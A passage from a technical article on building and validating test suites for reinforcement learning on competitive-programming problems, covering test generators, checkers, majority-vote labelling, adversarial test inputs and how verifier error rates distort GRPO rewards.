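HardTests tells the model not to check a constraint if doing so would take too long or make the code too complicated, as long as the generator can easily satisfy it. In the paper's example, the contestant must reconstruct a hidden permutation from a list of sums. Checking that the sums come from a real permutation means solving the problem, but a generator can start with a permutation and compute the sums. HardTests also tells the model to pay close attention to the words "it's guaranteed that", because they introduce a constraint the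 tests must satisfy.

### The four kinds of input in HardTests

He et al. have GPT-4o write some test inputs directly and produce others with several kinds of generator. GPT-4o's prompt includes the problem statement, a correct solution and the validator.

| Kind of input | How the model makes it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Written directly | Imitates the samples, with at most 300 characters per input | 10 |
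| Random | Writes one function that returns a random legal input | 20 |
| Sorted by answer | Writes one function for each category of answer, such as YES and NO | 10 per category |
| Aimed at faulty or slow programs | Writes one function for each way a program might fail | 10 per function |

These are the numbers produced before the validator removes illegal inputs. A problem gets either random inputs or inputs sorted by answer, never both. Sorting by answer matters when one answer is rare. In one of the paper's examples, a program must find how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn a number $n$ into a number $m$, or print −1 if that is impossible. It is almost always impossible for two random numbers, so a program that always prints −1 would pass nearly every random test.

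To make inputs of the last kind, the model first describes some flawed programs and then works out when they would fail. One example in the instructions is the problem of repeatedly deleting pairs of identical neighbouring letters from a string of up to 100,000 letters. A slow program might scan the whole string, delete the pairs it finds and start again. It would need few scans for a random string, which has few pairs, and one scan would remove every pair from a string such as aabbccdd. In abcddcba, only the two d's are identical neighbours at first, and each deletion brings together one new pair. A string of 100,000 letters with this mirrored pattern needs 50,000 scans of 50,000 letters on average, or about 2.5 billion steps.

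Different kinds of input also catch different mistakes. Suppose a program for the multiplication problem divides $m$ by $n$ and counts the factors of 2 and 3 in the quotient, but forgets to check that nothing else is left. It wrongly prints 0 for $n = 2$ and $m = 10$, where the quotient is 5. None of the ten directly written inputs in the paper would catch this mistake. The inputs sorted by answer would also miss it, because $m$ is not divisible by $n$ in any of those where the task is impossible. The inputs designed for slow programs pair an $n$ from 1 to 5 with an $m$ above 400 million, so $m$ is often divisible by $n$. The program fails on most of the inputs where it is, so ten inputs of this kind would almost certainly catch the mistake.

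The random and answer-sorted inputs added about 22 points of precision on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the inputs aimed at faulty or slow programs added about 15. These targeted inputs added only 2.3 points on human submissions, probably because people test their programs for the obvious traps before submitting.

Making the tests for a problem cost an average of $0.23 in OpenAI fees. At that rate, the 32,500 problems that He and colleagues attempted would have cost about $7,500.

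### Writing a checker

A checker needs the input as well as the program's output, because it has to judge whether the output is a valid answer to that particular input. For the variant of the largest-block task that asks for the first and last positions of the best block, it could be:

```
check(values, program_output, reference_output):
    reject unless program_output is two whole numbers, first and last
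    reject unless 1 <= first <= last <= number of values
    total = sum of the values from first to last
    best  = the same sum for the block in reference_output
    if total < best: reject
    if total > best: report that the reference solution is wrong
    accept
```

If the reference prints "1 1" for the list 2, −2, 2, the checker also accepts "3 3" and "1 3" but rejects "2 3", whose values add up to 0. Without the checker's second line, a program could output positions that don't exist, and the checker might crash or read the wrong memory. The line that compares `total` with `best` checks that the block is optimal as well as legal.

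The checker should verify that an answer is legal before comparing it with the reference. The checker for the garden problem in Wang and colleagues' paper compares too early. It checks that the program has added up the dead flowers correctly and then compares the total with the reference. If the program's total is lower, the checker reports an error in the reference solution and stops before testing whether the important squares are covered and connected. A program that pours no concrete reports 0 dead flowers, so the checker reports a reference error even though the program's answer is wrong. This doesn't affect the reward if the sandbox counts both reference errors and wrong answers as failures, but it would mislead anyone who used these reports to find bad reference solutions.

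Most problems don't need a custom checker. Wang and colleagues let the agent choose from ready-made ones, which compare whole numbers, ignore differences in spacing or capital letters, or allow decimals a small error such as $10^{-6}$. The agent writes its own checker only if a problem has several correct answers. The system then tests this checker on the samples, using each sample output as both the program's answer and the reference. This shows whether the checker accepts the sample output, but not whether it accepts other correct answers or rejects wrong ones. According to Wang and colleagues, most mistakes that agents make in checkers cause the checker to reject correct answers.

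In the comparison by Cai, Zhu and colleagues, checkers raised TPR on every dataset but slightly lowered TNR, probably because a plain comparison of text happens to reject some wrong programs that a checker accepts. Suppose a program for the endpoint task also starts its best sum at 0, and prints "3 3" for the list 2, −2, 2. A plain comparison rejects it, but only because the reference printed "1 1". A checker accepts that output, so the suite needs a list of negative values to expose the bug. Checkers that are too lenient would also lower TNR. The lower TNR is no reason to go back to comparing text, because that would also reject a correct program that printed "3 3".

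### Outputs from reference solutions

For problems from contest archives, the builder runs a reference solution on each new input and stores the output. Wang and colleagues estimate that more than 100,000 programming problems have both a public statement and a correct solution, several times the number in CodeContests+.

A reference solution that passed the original judge may still fail on a new, harder input. He and colleagues therefore run up to eight human solutions per problem, starting with those from the most reliable sources. If two of them give equivalent outputs on more than 90% of the inputs, the outputs they agree on become the expected outputs. For problems with several correct answers, the checker decides whether two outputs are equivalent. The process failed for 5.85% of problems because no outputs passed this comparison, and for another 3.72% because the model produced no valid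 inputs.

Comparing solutions also helps catch some illegal inputs. On an empty list, one correct largest-block program may crash while another prints 0, and the disagreement shows that something is wrong. However, two accepted solutions may also disagree on a legal input that exposes a bug in one of them. If they differ on 3 inputs out of 40, they agree on 92.5% and pass the threshold, but the three disputed inputs have no agreed output. Those inputs may be the best tests in the set, so it would be worth running more solutions on them before discarding them.

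### Outputs from agreement between model-written programs

A problem newly invented by a language model has no existing human solutions. The usual approach is to have a model write several solutions, run them all on the same inputs and accept the output that most of them give. This assumes that correct programs all print the same output, while wrong ones tend to give different outputs.

*rStar-Coder* calls its version mutual verification. It accepts a new problem when a majority of the sampled programs give the same outputs across the whole set of inputs, and it then treats both those outputs and those programs as correct. Programs are much less likely to agree by accident on the whole set than on one input. Enough programs agreed on 24% of the new problems, but that figure doesn't measure how many of the accepted outputs are right.

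For each input, Wu and colleagues use the output that the most programs print as the expected output. Only identical outputs count as votes for the same answer, so this works badly for problems with several correct answers. If three correct programs print "1 1", "3 3" and "1 3", and two wrong ones both print "2 3", the expected output becomes "2 3".

Wu and colleagues next selected the best program for each problem to use as a worked solution for supervised fine-tuning. They randomly split the tests in half, scored the programs on one half with extra weight for larger inputs, and checked that the top-scoring program also did best on the other half. For 200,000 problems, this took 1.6 million solutions (8 per problem) and 24 million program runs (15 per solution). Finally, they had GPT-5 attempt each problem and removed the 36.9% on which it passed none of the tests, assuming that those problems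 were ambiguous or incomplete.

A vote among eight programs from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right output for 94.7% of the tests on 500 TACO problems that already had expected outputs, with 20 tests per problem. Results were worse for the model-written problems. People checked a sample of 150 by hand and found that 90.0% were well defined and that the voted outputs were correct for 87.3%. With a sample of that size, the true figure for correct outputs could plausibly be between about 81% and 92%.

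Part of the drop is unavoidable, since an ambiguous problem has no single correct output. TACO's problems may also be unusually easy to label, because they come from public websites and DeepSeek-R1 may have seen their solutions in training. The 87.3% is therefore the better guide to invented problems. However, Wu and colleagues measured it before a final round of filtering, which may have removed some errors.

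### When most programs make the same mistake

Suppose a model writes eight programs for the largest-block task. Five follow the textbook version and start the best sum at 0, and the other three are correct. The suite has 20 inputs, and 19 of them contain at least one positive value, so all eight programs agree on those. The last input is −4, −7, −3. Five programs print 0 and three print −3, so the majority vote makes 0 the expected output.

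The suite now rejects every correct program and accepts every program with the bug. Requiring programs to agree on all 20 inputs doesn't help, because the five wrong programs do. Holding back half the tests doesn't help either, because the same vote supplied the expected outputs for both halves, so a program with the bug passes both. If GPT-5 solves the problem correctly, it passes 19 of the 20 tests, so the problem stays in the dataset.

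More votes would fix this only if the programs made their mistakes independently. The table compares the vote's expected error rate under independence with the rate that Wu and colleagues measured on TACO. The expected rate assumes that each program is wrong on 23% of the tests, always with the same wrong output, and that a coin toss settles ties.

| Programs voting | Error rate if mistakes were independent | Measured error rate |
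|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4% | 5.6% |
| 8 | 5.4% | 5.3% |
| 16 | 1.0% | 4.9% |

If the programs failed independently, going from 4 programs to 16 would remove more than nine-tenths of the errors, but it removed about an eighth. The model must therefore make most of the remaining errors repeatedly.

Programs from different models are less likely to share a mistake. In a separate experiment on 500 TACO problems, four programs from DeepSeek-R1 gave the right output for 89.9% of the tests. Replacing two of them with programs from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B raised this to 92.6%. Some of the gain could come from Qwen being more accurate, and different models can still misread a statement in the same way. A slow program that tries every block avoids mistakes in the clever method, but it will also print 0 if the model wrote it to allow an empty block.

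A stricter vote can remove useful tests. If the builder keeps a test only when at least seven of the eight programs agree, it discards the list of negative values, and all the remaining expected outputs are correct. But that list was the only test that could tell the correct programs from the faulty ones, so all eight programs pass the remaining 19 tests. Programs tend to disagree most on difficult inputs, so a high threshold removes those first.

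## Adding tests aimed at wrong programs that still pass

A test generator can only expose the mistakes its author thought of. A builder with an archive of programs and their verdicts can work more directly by running the current tests on those programs, listing the ones the tests misclassify, and changing the tests until the verdicts are right.

In one Codeforces problem, a program must write a number $N$ as the sum of four different positive whole numbers, at least three of which are products of two different primes. *CodeHacker* describes a submission that always prints 6, 10, 14 and $N - 30$. It fails only when $N$ is 36, 40 or 44, because the last number then repeats one of the others. A random large $N$ would never expose the mistake, but anyone who reads the program can quickly work out the three values that do.

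Adding tests can't fix a suite that rejects correct programs. The builder has to remove or repair a test instead, or change the checker or the time limit.

### The CodeContests-O loop

Cai, Zhu and colleagues built CodeContests-O by repeating this process with GPT-5. To save computation, they started from the generators that CodeContests+ already had. For each problem, the loop runs as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the problem statement and the existing generator, summarises the input limits and lists likely mistakes. It improves the generator if necessary and writes commands to run it.
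2. The system runs the commands, and the reference solution computes the expected outputs.
3. The system runs the archived programs on the tests. After filtering, a problem has 309 correct and 594 wrong programs on average.
4. GPT-5 receives a report of the correct programs that failed, the wrong programs that passed, the commands that crashed and the tests on which the reference solution itself failed.
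5. GPT-5 looks for the causes and returns edits to the generator, a list of commands to drop and a list of commands to add. It revises the checker in a similar way.
6. The loop returns to step 2 until the TPR is at least 95% and the TNR at least 90%, or until GPT-5 has made three revisions.

Each edit consists of a fragment of the generator and its replacement, so the rest of the program stays the same. If the fragment doesn't match the generator exactly, the system skips the edit. A new command may then call an option that doesn't exist, but the next report will show the crash.

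The report has to fit in GPT-5's input. A list of 200,000 values is too long, so the report includes the command that produced it instead. The report also replaces long outputs with a placeholder, so GPT-5 has to work out the failure from the program's code. After each round, the system discards the earlier versions and reports. This saves space, but GPT-5 could again propose a command it had dropped for good reason.

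The two error rates improved at different times:

| Stage | TPR | Change in points | TNR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tests | 86.04% | | 89.42% | |
| First revision | 89.20% | +3.16 | 89.62% | +0.20 |
| Second revision | 89.35% | +0.15 | 90.30% | +0.68 |
| Third revision | 89.37% | +0.02 | 90.89% | +0.59 |

The first revision produced 95% of the gain in TPR, probably because faulty tests and checkers are easy to spot once correct programs fail. Most of the gain in TNR came later. Some of the tests GPT-5 dropped in the first round must also have been rejecting wrong programs, so removing them may have offset part of that round's progress. TNR was still rising at the third revision, so the limit of three revisions looks like a budget decision.

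TPR stopped rising well short of the 95% target, and some of the remaining failures may not be caused by the tests. *CodeHacker* measured a TPR of about 96% for CodeContests+, while the CodeContests-O comparison reported 84% to 86%. It also found that HardTests accepted 98% of correct programs on problems with one right answer and 87% on the others, both far above the disputed 68%. *CodeHacker* used only C++ programs and copied Codeforces' compilers and settings. If correct programs fail in the other evaluation because its sandbox is slower or its time limits are tighter, GPT-5 can't fix the cause by editing a generator. It can only drop the large tests on which those programs run out of time, which raises TPR but also lets slow programs pass.

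### Writing the wrong programs first

Some problems have no archive of wrong submissions. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a language model, Kimi K2, write the wrong programs instead. Their method, RobustTests, prompts the model nine times per problem for Python programs with subtle faults, such as a missed boundary case or a loop that ends too early. The team runs each program on the existing tests and keeps it if it passes some and fails others. If several programs fail the same tests, the team keeps only one of them.

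This filter discards the most useful programs. A wrong program that passes every existing test reveals a gap in the suite, but without a trusted verdict the team can't tell it from a correct program. Every remaining program fails at least one existing test. New tests based on these programs may also catch unknown mistakes, but only by chance.

Kimi K2 then receives a batch of the faulty programs and a correct solution, and writes inputs on which their outputs should differ. A validator removes illegal inputs, and the reference solution recomputes the outputs. A test stays only if at least one faulty program fails it. Because the model writes these inputs directly, they are short, so the suite still depends on its older tests to catch slow programs.

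The last step cuts the combined suite to about 40 tests. Each test has a row of ones and zeros that records which faulty programs fail it, and the k-means algorithm groups tests with similar rows. The team takes one test from each group in turn, starting with the most typical. Suppose a suite for the largest-block problem has 100 lists of negative values and one list of 200,000 ones. Ten tests chosen at random would include the long list only about one time in ten. If the long list has its own group, choosing from each group in turn always includes it.

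The paper follows one problem through the whole process. The program receives a tree (a network with exactly one route between any two points) and, for each point, the sum of its distances to all the others. It must find the length of every link, and the problem guarantees that whole-number lengths of at least 1 fit the sums. The problem had 177 tests, and Kimi K2, given 12 faulty programs, added 75. The validator removed two of the 252, and two more exposed no faulty program. The selection step then reduced the remaining 248 to 40.

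One of the 75, which the paper prints as a representative example, is illegal because no whole-number link lengths fit its distance sums. It has six points in a row, with sums of 15, 12, 9, 9, 12 and 15. Let $L$ be the length of the first link. Moving from the first point to the second makes one distance longer by $L$ and five shorter by $L$, so the sum must fall by $4L$. It falls by 3, so $L$ would have to be 3/4. The validator checks the tree and the range of the numbers, but not whether any whole-number lengths fit the sums. The reference solution prints an answer anyway, and that becomes the expected output.

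The selection rule makes such tests more likely to be kept. When an input has no right answer, programs tend to print different outputs, so at least one faulty program's output will probably differ from the reference solution's. A second correct program's output may differ too. In an audit of about 3,300 problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the validators rejected around 30% of the new tests, and that about 10% of the tests they accepted were still invalid. At that rate, a suite of 40 tests would contain about four invalid ones. Zhang and colleagues respond by giving partial credit in training. They could also require several correct programs to produce the same output for each test, as He and colleagues did.

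They don't report TPR or TNR. Their measure of quality, Test case Space Polarization (TSP), is

$$\text{TSP} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}\left(-\frac{n_s}{N}\log_2\frac{n_s}{N}\right)$$

Here $M$ is the number of faulty programs, $N$ is the number of tests, and $n_s$ is presumably the number of tests that expose the same set $s$ of programs. With 40 tests, the sum is 0 if they all expose the same programs, 2 if they fall into four equal groups, and about 5.3 if no two expose the same set. RobustTests scored 7% higher than CodeContests+, which is evidence that its tests are more varied. The score doesn't show that they are more accurate, because an illegal test that fails an unusual set of programs also raises it.

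### Attacking one submission at a time

In some contests, Codeforces lets contestants "hack" one another's accepted programs by submitting an input that makes them fail. *CodeHacker* uses a language model to hack archived submissions that the official judge rejected but the CodeContests+ tests accept. The team found about 6,000 such submissions. RobustTests can't identify these programs, but *CodeHacker* can because it uses the official verdict, which shows that they are wrong.

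Before attacking any submission, the model looks for faults in the validator and the checker. It tests the validator with an illegal input, which should be rejected, and an unusual legal one, which should be accepted. This exposed some validators that were too strict and others that were too lenient. In a problem about memory blocks of size $2^b$, $b$ may be 0, but the CodeContests+ validator required at least 1 and so rejected every test with a block of size 1. In a problem with at most 100,000 pairs of friends, the validator allowed almost 2 million, enough to make a correct program run out of time.

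For the checker, the model generates a wrong output that looks right and a right output that differs from the reference. A mistake in these outputs could make the checker worse, so the model uses tiny inputs and explains its answer step by step, and a second model reviews it. People intervened in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems where checking an output itself requires a hard algorithm.

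To attack a submission, the model reads the code and runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs. It can also use Python to calculate, for example, whether a total would overflow. It then writes a generator for an input that should break the program, with up to five attempts. A separate module targets programs that compare strings by hashing them, or reducing each string to a number. It searches for two different strings that hash to the same number. This attack applied to only 0.4% of submissions, but it broke all of them.

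DeepSeek V3.2 was the most successful attacker, breaking 64.8% of the wrong programs it targeted and leaving about a third unbroken. With its reasoning mode switched off, it broke only 23.8%. GPT-5-mini broke 51.4%, or 46.6% when it could not revise a failed attack. Removing any other component lowered its rate by less than two points. Most of the success therefore seems to come from showing the program to a model that reasons well.

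The paper measured each step on 1,000 problems that need a checker:

| Tests and tools | TNR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% |
| With better validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With better checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With tests from the attacks as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

Better validators lowered TNR slightly, because some wrong programs had failed only on illegal inputs. For example, a program might store a total in a 32-bit integer that can overflow, but fail only because it crashes on an empty list, which the problem doesn't allow. Once the validator removes the empty list, the program passes because no remaining test triggers the overflow.

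The attacks raised TNR by 12 points to 96%, catching three-quarters of the wrong programs that had still passed. CodeContests-O's three revisions added 1.5 points, but the two studies used different programs. As with CodeContests-O, the TNR was measured partly on the wrong programs used to develop the tests, so the suite may catch fewer mistakes in programs that weren't attacked.

### What a new failure means

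New tests will sometimes fail programs that the original judge accepted. The program may be wrong, the test may be invalid, the problem may be unsuitable for the way the suite judges answers, or the sandbox may be at fault. The pattern of failures usually helps to tell these causes apart. The table shows invented results for 40 accepted programs on the largest-block problem. The last row is for the version that asks for the block's first and last positions.

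| New test | Results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −7, −3 | 38 print −3 and 2 print 0 | Two programs are wrong |
| An empty list | 22 crash, 15 print 0 and 3 print $-10^9$ | The test is invalid |
| 200,000 values, all 1 | 31 C++ programs pass and 9 Python programs time out | The time limit is too short for Python |
| 2, −2, 2 | 20 print "1 1", 12 print "1 3" and 8 print "3 3" | The problem needs a checker |

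A majority vote can't settle the first case, since most of the accepted programs could share the bug. A builder should look for a smaller input that causes the same disagreement and check the answer with a slow program that tries every possibility. The list −4, −7, −3 has only six blocks, so a person can check the answer by hand.

When a supposedly correct program fails a test, the instructions for CodeContests-O treat the test as wrong, whereas *CodeHacker* treats the program as wrong and takes a lower TPR as a sign of a more rigorous suite. That interpretation is plausible for *CodeHacker*'s own results, because the attacks lowered TPR by only about 0.2 points and some accepted submissions do have bugs. Expert programmers also checked 600 of the new tests and found them all valid, so probably no more than about 0.5% of the new tests are invalid.

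A lower TPR is generally not a reliable sign of better tests, though. Among the suites that *CodeHacker* compared on problems with several correct answers, TACO's had the lowest TPR, 82.67%. It rejected about one in six programs that had been accepted as correct, and it is implausible that so many of them were wrong.

Chambon and colleagues at Meta allowed for faults in both programs and tests when they built DMC-Optim, their version of CodeContests. A language model wrote ten input generators per problem, and the team drew 15 candidates from each. They kept an input only if human solutions agreed on its output. They then filtered the tests before relabelling programs and dropping problems, because a single invalid test could otherwise cause many correct programs to be labelled wrong.

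The added tests were needed. In the team's random sample of 300 problems, 257 had new correctness tests. On 81 of those 257 (32%), more than 5% of wrong programs had passed the original tests.

The filters removed more than three-quarters of the problems:

| Requirement | Problems removed | Problems left |
|---|---|---|
| Original collection | | 12,275 |
| No overlap with benchmarks, and a clear statement | 807 | 11,468 |
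| At least one correct and one wrong Python program | 4,762 | 6,706 |
| Programs that behave as labelled when run again | 2,778 | 3,928 |
| New tests that pass the quality filters | 867 | 3,061 |
| Survives every later filtering pass | 83 | 2,978 |
| New tests of both correctness and speed | 255 | 2,723 |

The team removed 8,347 of the 9,552 discarded problems in the first three steps, before it had written any tests, largely because it used only Python programs. Many of those problems probably have good C++ submissions. Another 2,210 had correct Python programs but no wrong ones, and a builder could try to keep them by having a model write wrong programs, as Zhang and colleagues did. Disagreements over the new tests account for at most 1,205 problems, or 31% of those that reached that stage.

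### When to stop

A fixed target such as a TNR of 90% suits some problems better than others. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the builder wants a share $q$ of the accepted programs to be correct, the precision formula gives the TNR that the suite needs:

$$\text{TNR} \geq 1 - \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}$$

If the TPR is 95% and the desired precision is 90%, the tests need a TNR of about 89% for a problem that the model solves half the time, and almost 99% for one that it solves a tenth of the time. The CodeContests-O threshold is therefore reasonable for problems of medium difficulty but too low for hard ones.

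A sensible rule is to hold some programs out of the revision process and stop when the suite reaches a TPR of 95% and the required TNR on them. The builder should also stop when a round catches none of the held-out wrong programs that had passed before, or when the budget runs out. If TPR is still low then, the builder should remove the problem from the training set, because correct answers to it would often receive no reward. If only TNR is low, the builder can save the problem for later, because $p$ rises as the model improves and the required TNR falls.

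Cai, Zhu and colleagues name computation as their method's main limitation. With about 900 programs and 40 tests per problem, testing all 11,682 problems once takes about 420 million program runs. Testing the initial suite and all three revisions could take 1.7 billion, though problems that reach the target early need fewer. The intermediate rounds would take much less computation if the builder used a small set of wrong programs with different mistakes, like the roughly 11 per problem in TC-Bench, and saved the full archive for the final measurement.

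Strict filtering also shrinks the dataset. DMC-Optim kept 22% of its original collection, while CodeContests-O kept nearly all the problems it worked on, including many that missed its targets. A dataset builder who publishes the error rates for each problem, as Wang and colleagues did, can let users decide how strictly to filter.

The tests may also fit one collection of mistakes too closely. *CodeHacker* learned from human C++ submissions, and RobustTests from Python programs written by one model instructed to make particular kinds of error. A model in training will make other mistakes that no archive contains yet. One way to find them is to take several rollouts that passed every test for the same problem and run them on new legal inputs. If each input has only one correct output and two programs disagree on an input, at least one program is wrong. That input is then a candidate for the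 next test.

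## Turning test results into a reward

During training, software must turn thousands of programs into rewards within minutes, without human review. A good test suite helps only if that software finds the right code, runs it under fair conditions and combines the test results sensibly.

### From rollout to verdict

A rollout mixes reasoning, explanation and code, so the verifier first has to find the program. Chen and colleagues take the Python code block that follows the marker for the end of the model's reasoning. Rollouts without such a block get a reward of 0, including those with sound reasoning that reach the length limit before the code. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that penalising these cut-off answers adds noise to the reward. Leaving these answers out of the update helps when the length limit is short, but not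 when it is long.

The sandbox then runs the program on each test case. It stops any run that exceeds the time or memory limit, and it should block access to the network and the stored answers. The software compares each output with the stored answer or runs a checker on it, then combines the results into one number. Chen and colleagues give a reward of 1 if the program passes every test within the time limit, and 0 otherwise.

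When the reward requires passing every test, the sandbox can stop at the first failure. Suppose a quadratic-time program for the largest-block task would time out on all ten large inputs, each with a limit of two seconds. Stopping after the first timeout takes 2 seconds instead of 20. A reward for the share of tests passed needs all ten results, so it takes longer to compute.

### What checking costs

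Chen and colleagues' 64 processes took 552.4 seconds for 1,024 programs and 3.9 seconds for 1,024 mathematics answers. If all 64 were busy throughout, that is about 35 seconds of processor time per program and a quarter of a second per mathematics answer.

Early in the team's code training, each step used 128 problems with 8 rollouts each, or 1,024 programs. At the measured speed, checking adds more than nine minutes to every step, or about ten hours to one pass through the 8,520 problems. If the team's 128 graphics processors sat idle during the checks, each step would waste almost 20 processor-hours. The team trained on mathematics and code in separate stages because mathematics answers are faster to check and, in a mixed batch, would have to wait for the programs.

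The number of tests a trainer can afford depends on how long each one runs. If $N$ programs each run on $m$ tests of $t$ seconds, and $W$ processes share the work, a step needs roughly

$$\frac{N \cdot m \cdot t}{W}$$

seconds of checking. At the 0.088 seconds that Chambon and colleagues measured for an average CodeContests test, 1,024 programs on 64 processes need about 56 seconds for 40 tests and almost five minutes for 200. Of the larger tests that the team generated to measure speed, 95% took less than 1.3 seconds. Forty tests of 1.3 seconds each would take about 14 minutes.

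Five of those large tests therefore take about as long to run as 74 small ones. If a suite has few large inputs, adding large tests is usually a better use of that time. A trainer can also add processors. The runs are independent, so running ten times as many processes in parallel takes about a tenth of the time.

### How one wrong verdict changes the update

GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group, so a wrong verdict on one program changes the advantage of every rollout in the group. The table shows the effect of a single error in a group of eight.

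| Correct rollouts | Error | Advantages with a sound verifier | Advantages with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One wrong program passes | No update | That program +2.65, the others −0.38 |
| 1 | The correct program fails | Correct +2.65, wrong −0.38 | No update |
| 4 | One correct program fails | Correct +1.00, wrong −1.00 | That program −0.77, other correct ones +1.29, wrong ones −0.77 |
| 4 | One wrong program passes | Correct +1.00, wrong −1.00 | That program +0.77, correct ones +0.77, other wrong ones −1.29 |
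| 8 | One correct program fails | No update | That program −2.65, the others +0.38 |

In the middle rows, the update still pushes most rollouts in the right direction. The error does the most harm in the top and bottom rows, where correct rewards would produce no update, so the whole update comes from the error. Many trainers skip groups in which every rollout has the same reward. For a problem that the model can't solve, this filter discards every correctly judged group and keeps only groups with a false positive, which reinforce wrong solutions.

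Dividing by the standard deviation gives a lone false positive a large advantage. In a group of $G$ rollouts, the only accepted one has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for 8 rollouts and 7.94 for 64. The update averages over the group, so the weight of that one error falls from about 0.33 to 0.12, but 64 rollouts give eight times as many chances for a false pass. Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between group size and repeated errors as an open question. They also describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, which reduces the advantage of a lone accepted rollout in a group of eight from 2.65 to 0.875.

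### When errors are random

In the simplest model of verifier error, every wrong program passes with the same probability $a$ and every correct one fails with the same probability $b$. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. A correct program earns 1 with probability $1-b$, and a wrong one with probability $a$, so the expected reward is

$$E[r \mid r^*] = r^*(1-b) + (1-r^*)\,a = a + (1-a-b)\,r^*$$

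Subtracting the group mean removes the constant $a$ and leaves the true reward multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$, the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong programs. This gap is known as Youden's index and equals TPR + TNR − 1. When $a + b = 1$, correct and wrong programs pass equally often and the model learns nothing. When $a + b > 1$, wrong programs pass more often and training moves the model towards them. For example, if $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.7$, 60% of wrong programs pass but only 30% of correct ones do.

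Some real test suites are close to that point. For the 4,000 or so CodeContests problems whose original tests rejected almost every program, $J$ lies between −0.1 and +0.1. A dataset with an average $J$ of 0.7 can still contain problems whose tests reward the wrong answer.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and errors change that too. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of noisy rewards, the average advantage of correct rollouts exceeds that of wrong ones by

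$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where $q$ is the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts. This formula makes it possible to compare two verifiers with the same $J$ of 0.7, one that makes only false positives and one that makes only false negatives.

| Share of rollouts that are correct | No errors | $a = 0.3$, $b = 0$ | $a = 0$, $b = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
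| 90% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |

On hard problems, false positives weaken the signal much more than false negatives do, and on easy problems the reverse is true. Training data for reasoning models leans towards hard problems, so a builder who has to choose should usually prefer the stricter suite. The code-generation experiments in Gupta and Joshi's *Rate or Fate?* are consistent with this. With $J$ at 0.3, the final score was 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

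Models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, although the rewards for 40% of the training questions were reversed. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. At that rate $J$ is 0.4, which should only have slowed learning. The formula describes the average update, and a real run also depends on the model and the training settings.

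Studies disagree about whether random errors only delay learning or also lower the final result. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes that they do lower it. Gupta and Joshi trace much of the disagreement to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its reference copy. Training settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the reward signal, so the model settles closer to where it started, and training for longer won't make up the difference.

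### Correcting for known error rates

If a trainer knows $a$ and $b$, the formula for the expected reward can be run in reverse. Cai and colleagues propose two ways to do this. Their backward correction replaces each observed reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Suppose the tests accept 10% of wrong answers ($a = 0.1$) and reject 20% of correct ones ($b = 0.2$). An accepted answer then gets a reward of $0.9/0.7 \approx 1.29$, and a rejected one gets $-0.1/0.7 \approx -0.14$. The average reward is $0.8 \times 1.29 - 0.2 \times 0.14 \approx 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the corrected rewards are right on average. But when $a + b$ is close to 1, the denominator $1 - a - b$ is close to 0, and a single verdict can produce a very large reward.

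The forward correction avoids the division and needs only $b$. It multiplies the update for an accepted answer by $b$ and the update for a rejected answer by $b - 1$, here 0.2 and −0.8. The multiplier then averages $0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0$ for correct answers and $0.1 \times 0.2 - 0.9 \times 0.8 = -0.7$ for wrong ones. On average, the update has no direct effect on correct answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, correct answers become more likely.

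Neither correction works if a trainer puts the new values into standard GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation undoes any shift or rescaling of the rewards. If two of eight answers pass, the advantages are +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a fail, whether the rewards are 1 and 0 or 1.29 and −0.14. Cai and colleagues therefore don't divide by the group's standard deviation and use the corrected values directly, with a fixed or slowly changing scale. By default, the forward correction doesn't subtract the group mean either, so even a group in which every answer fails produces an update.

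They tested the corrections on mathematics. With artificial errors at $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, both corrections did better than uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. For real errors, they estimated $b$ during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small language model for a second opinion, which they call an appeal. The table gives the average pass@1 on six mathematics benchmarks.

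| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Checker with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the ordinary checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points on all four models, but it is less clear that the gain came from removing the effect of verifier errors. Overturning rejections on appeal, which targets the errors directly, lowered the score for three of the four models. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's usual normalisation, which the uncorrected runs apparently kept, and that change alone could affect the results.

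Another limitation is that the corrections adjust averages without identifying which verdicts were wrong, so a faulty program that passes still gets the value for an accepted answer. Random errors would even out over a larger set of runs, but the errors test suites make are not random.

### Why the same wrong program keeps passing

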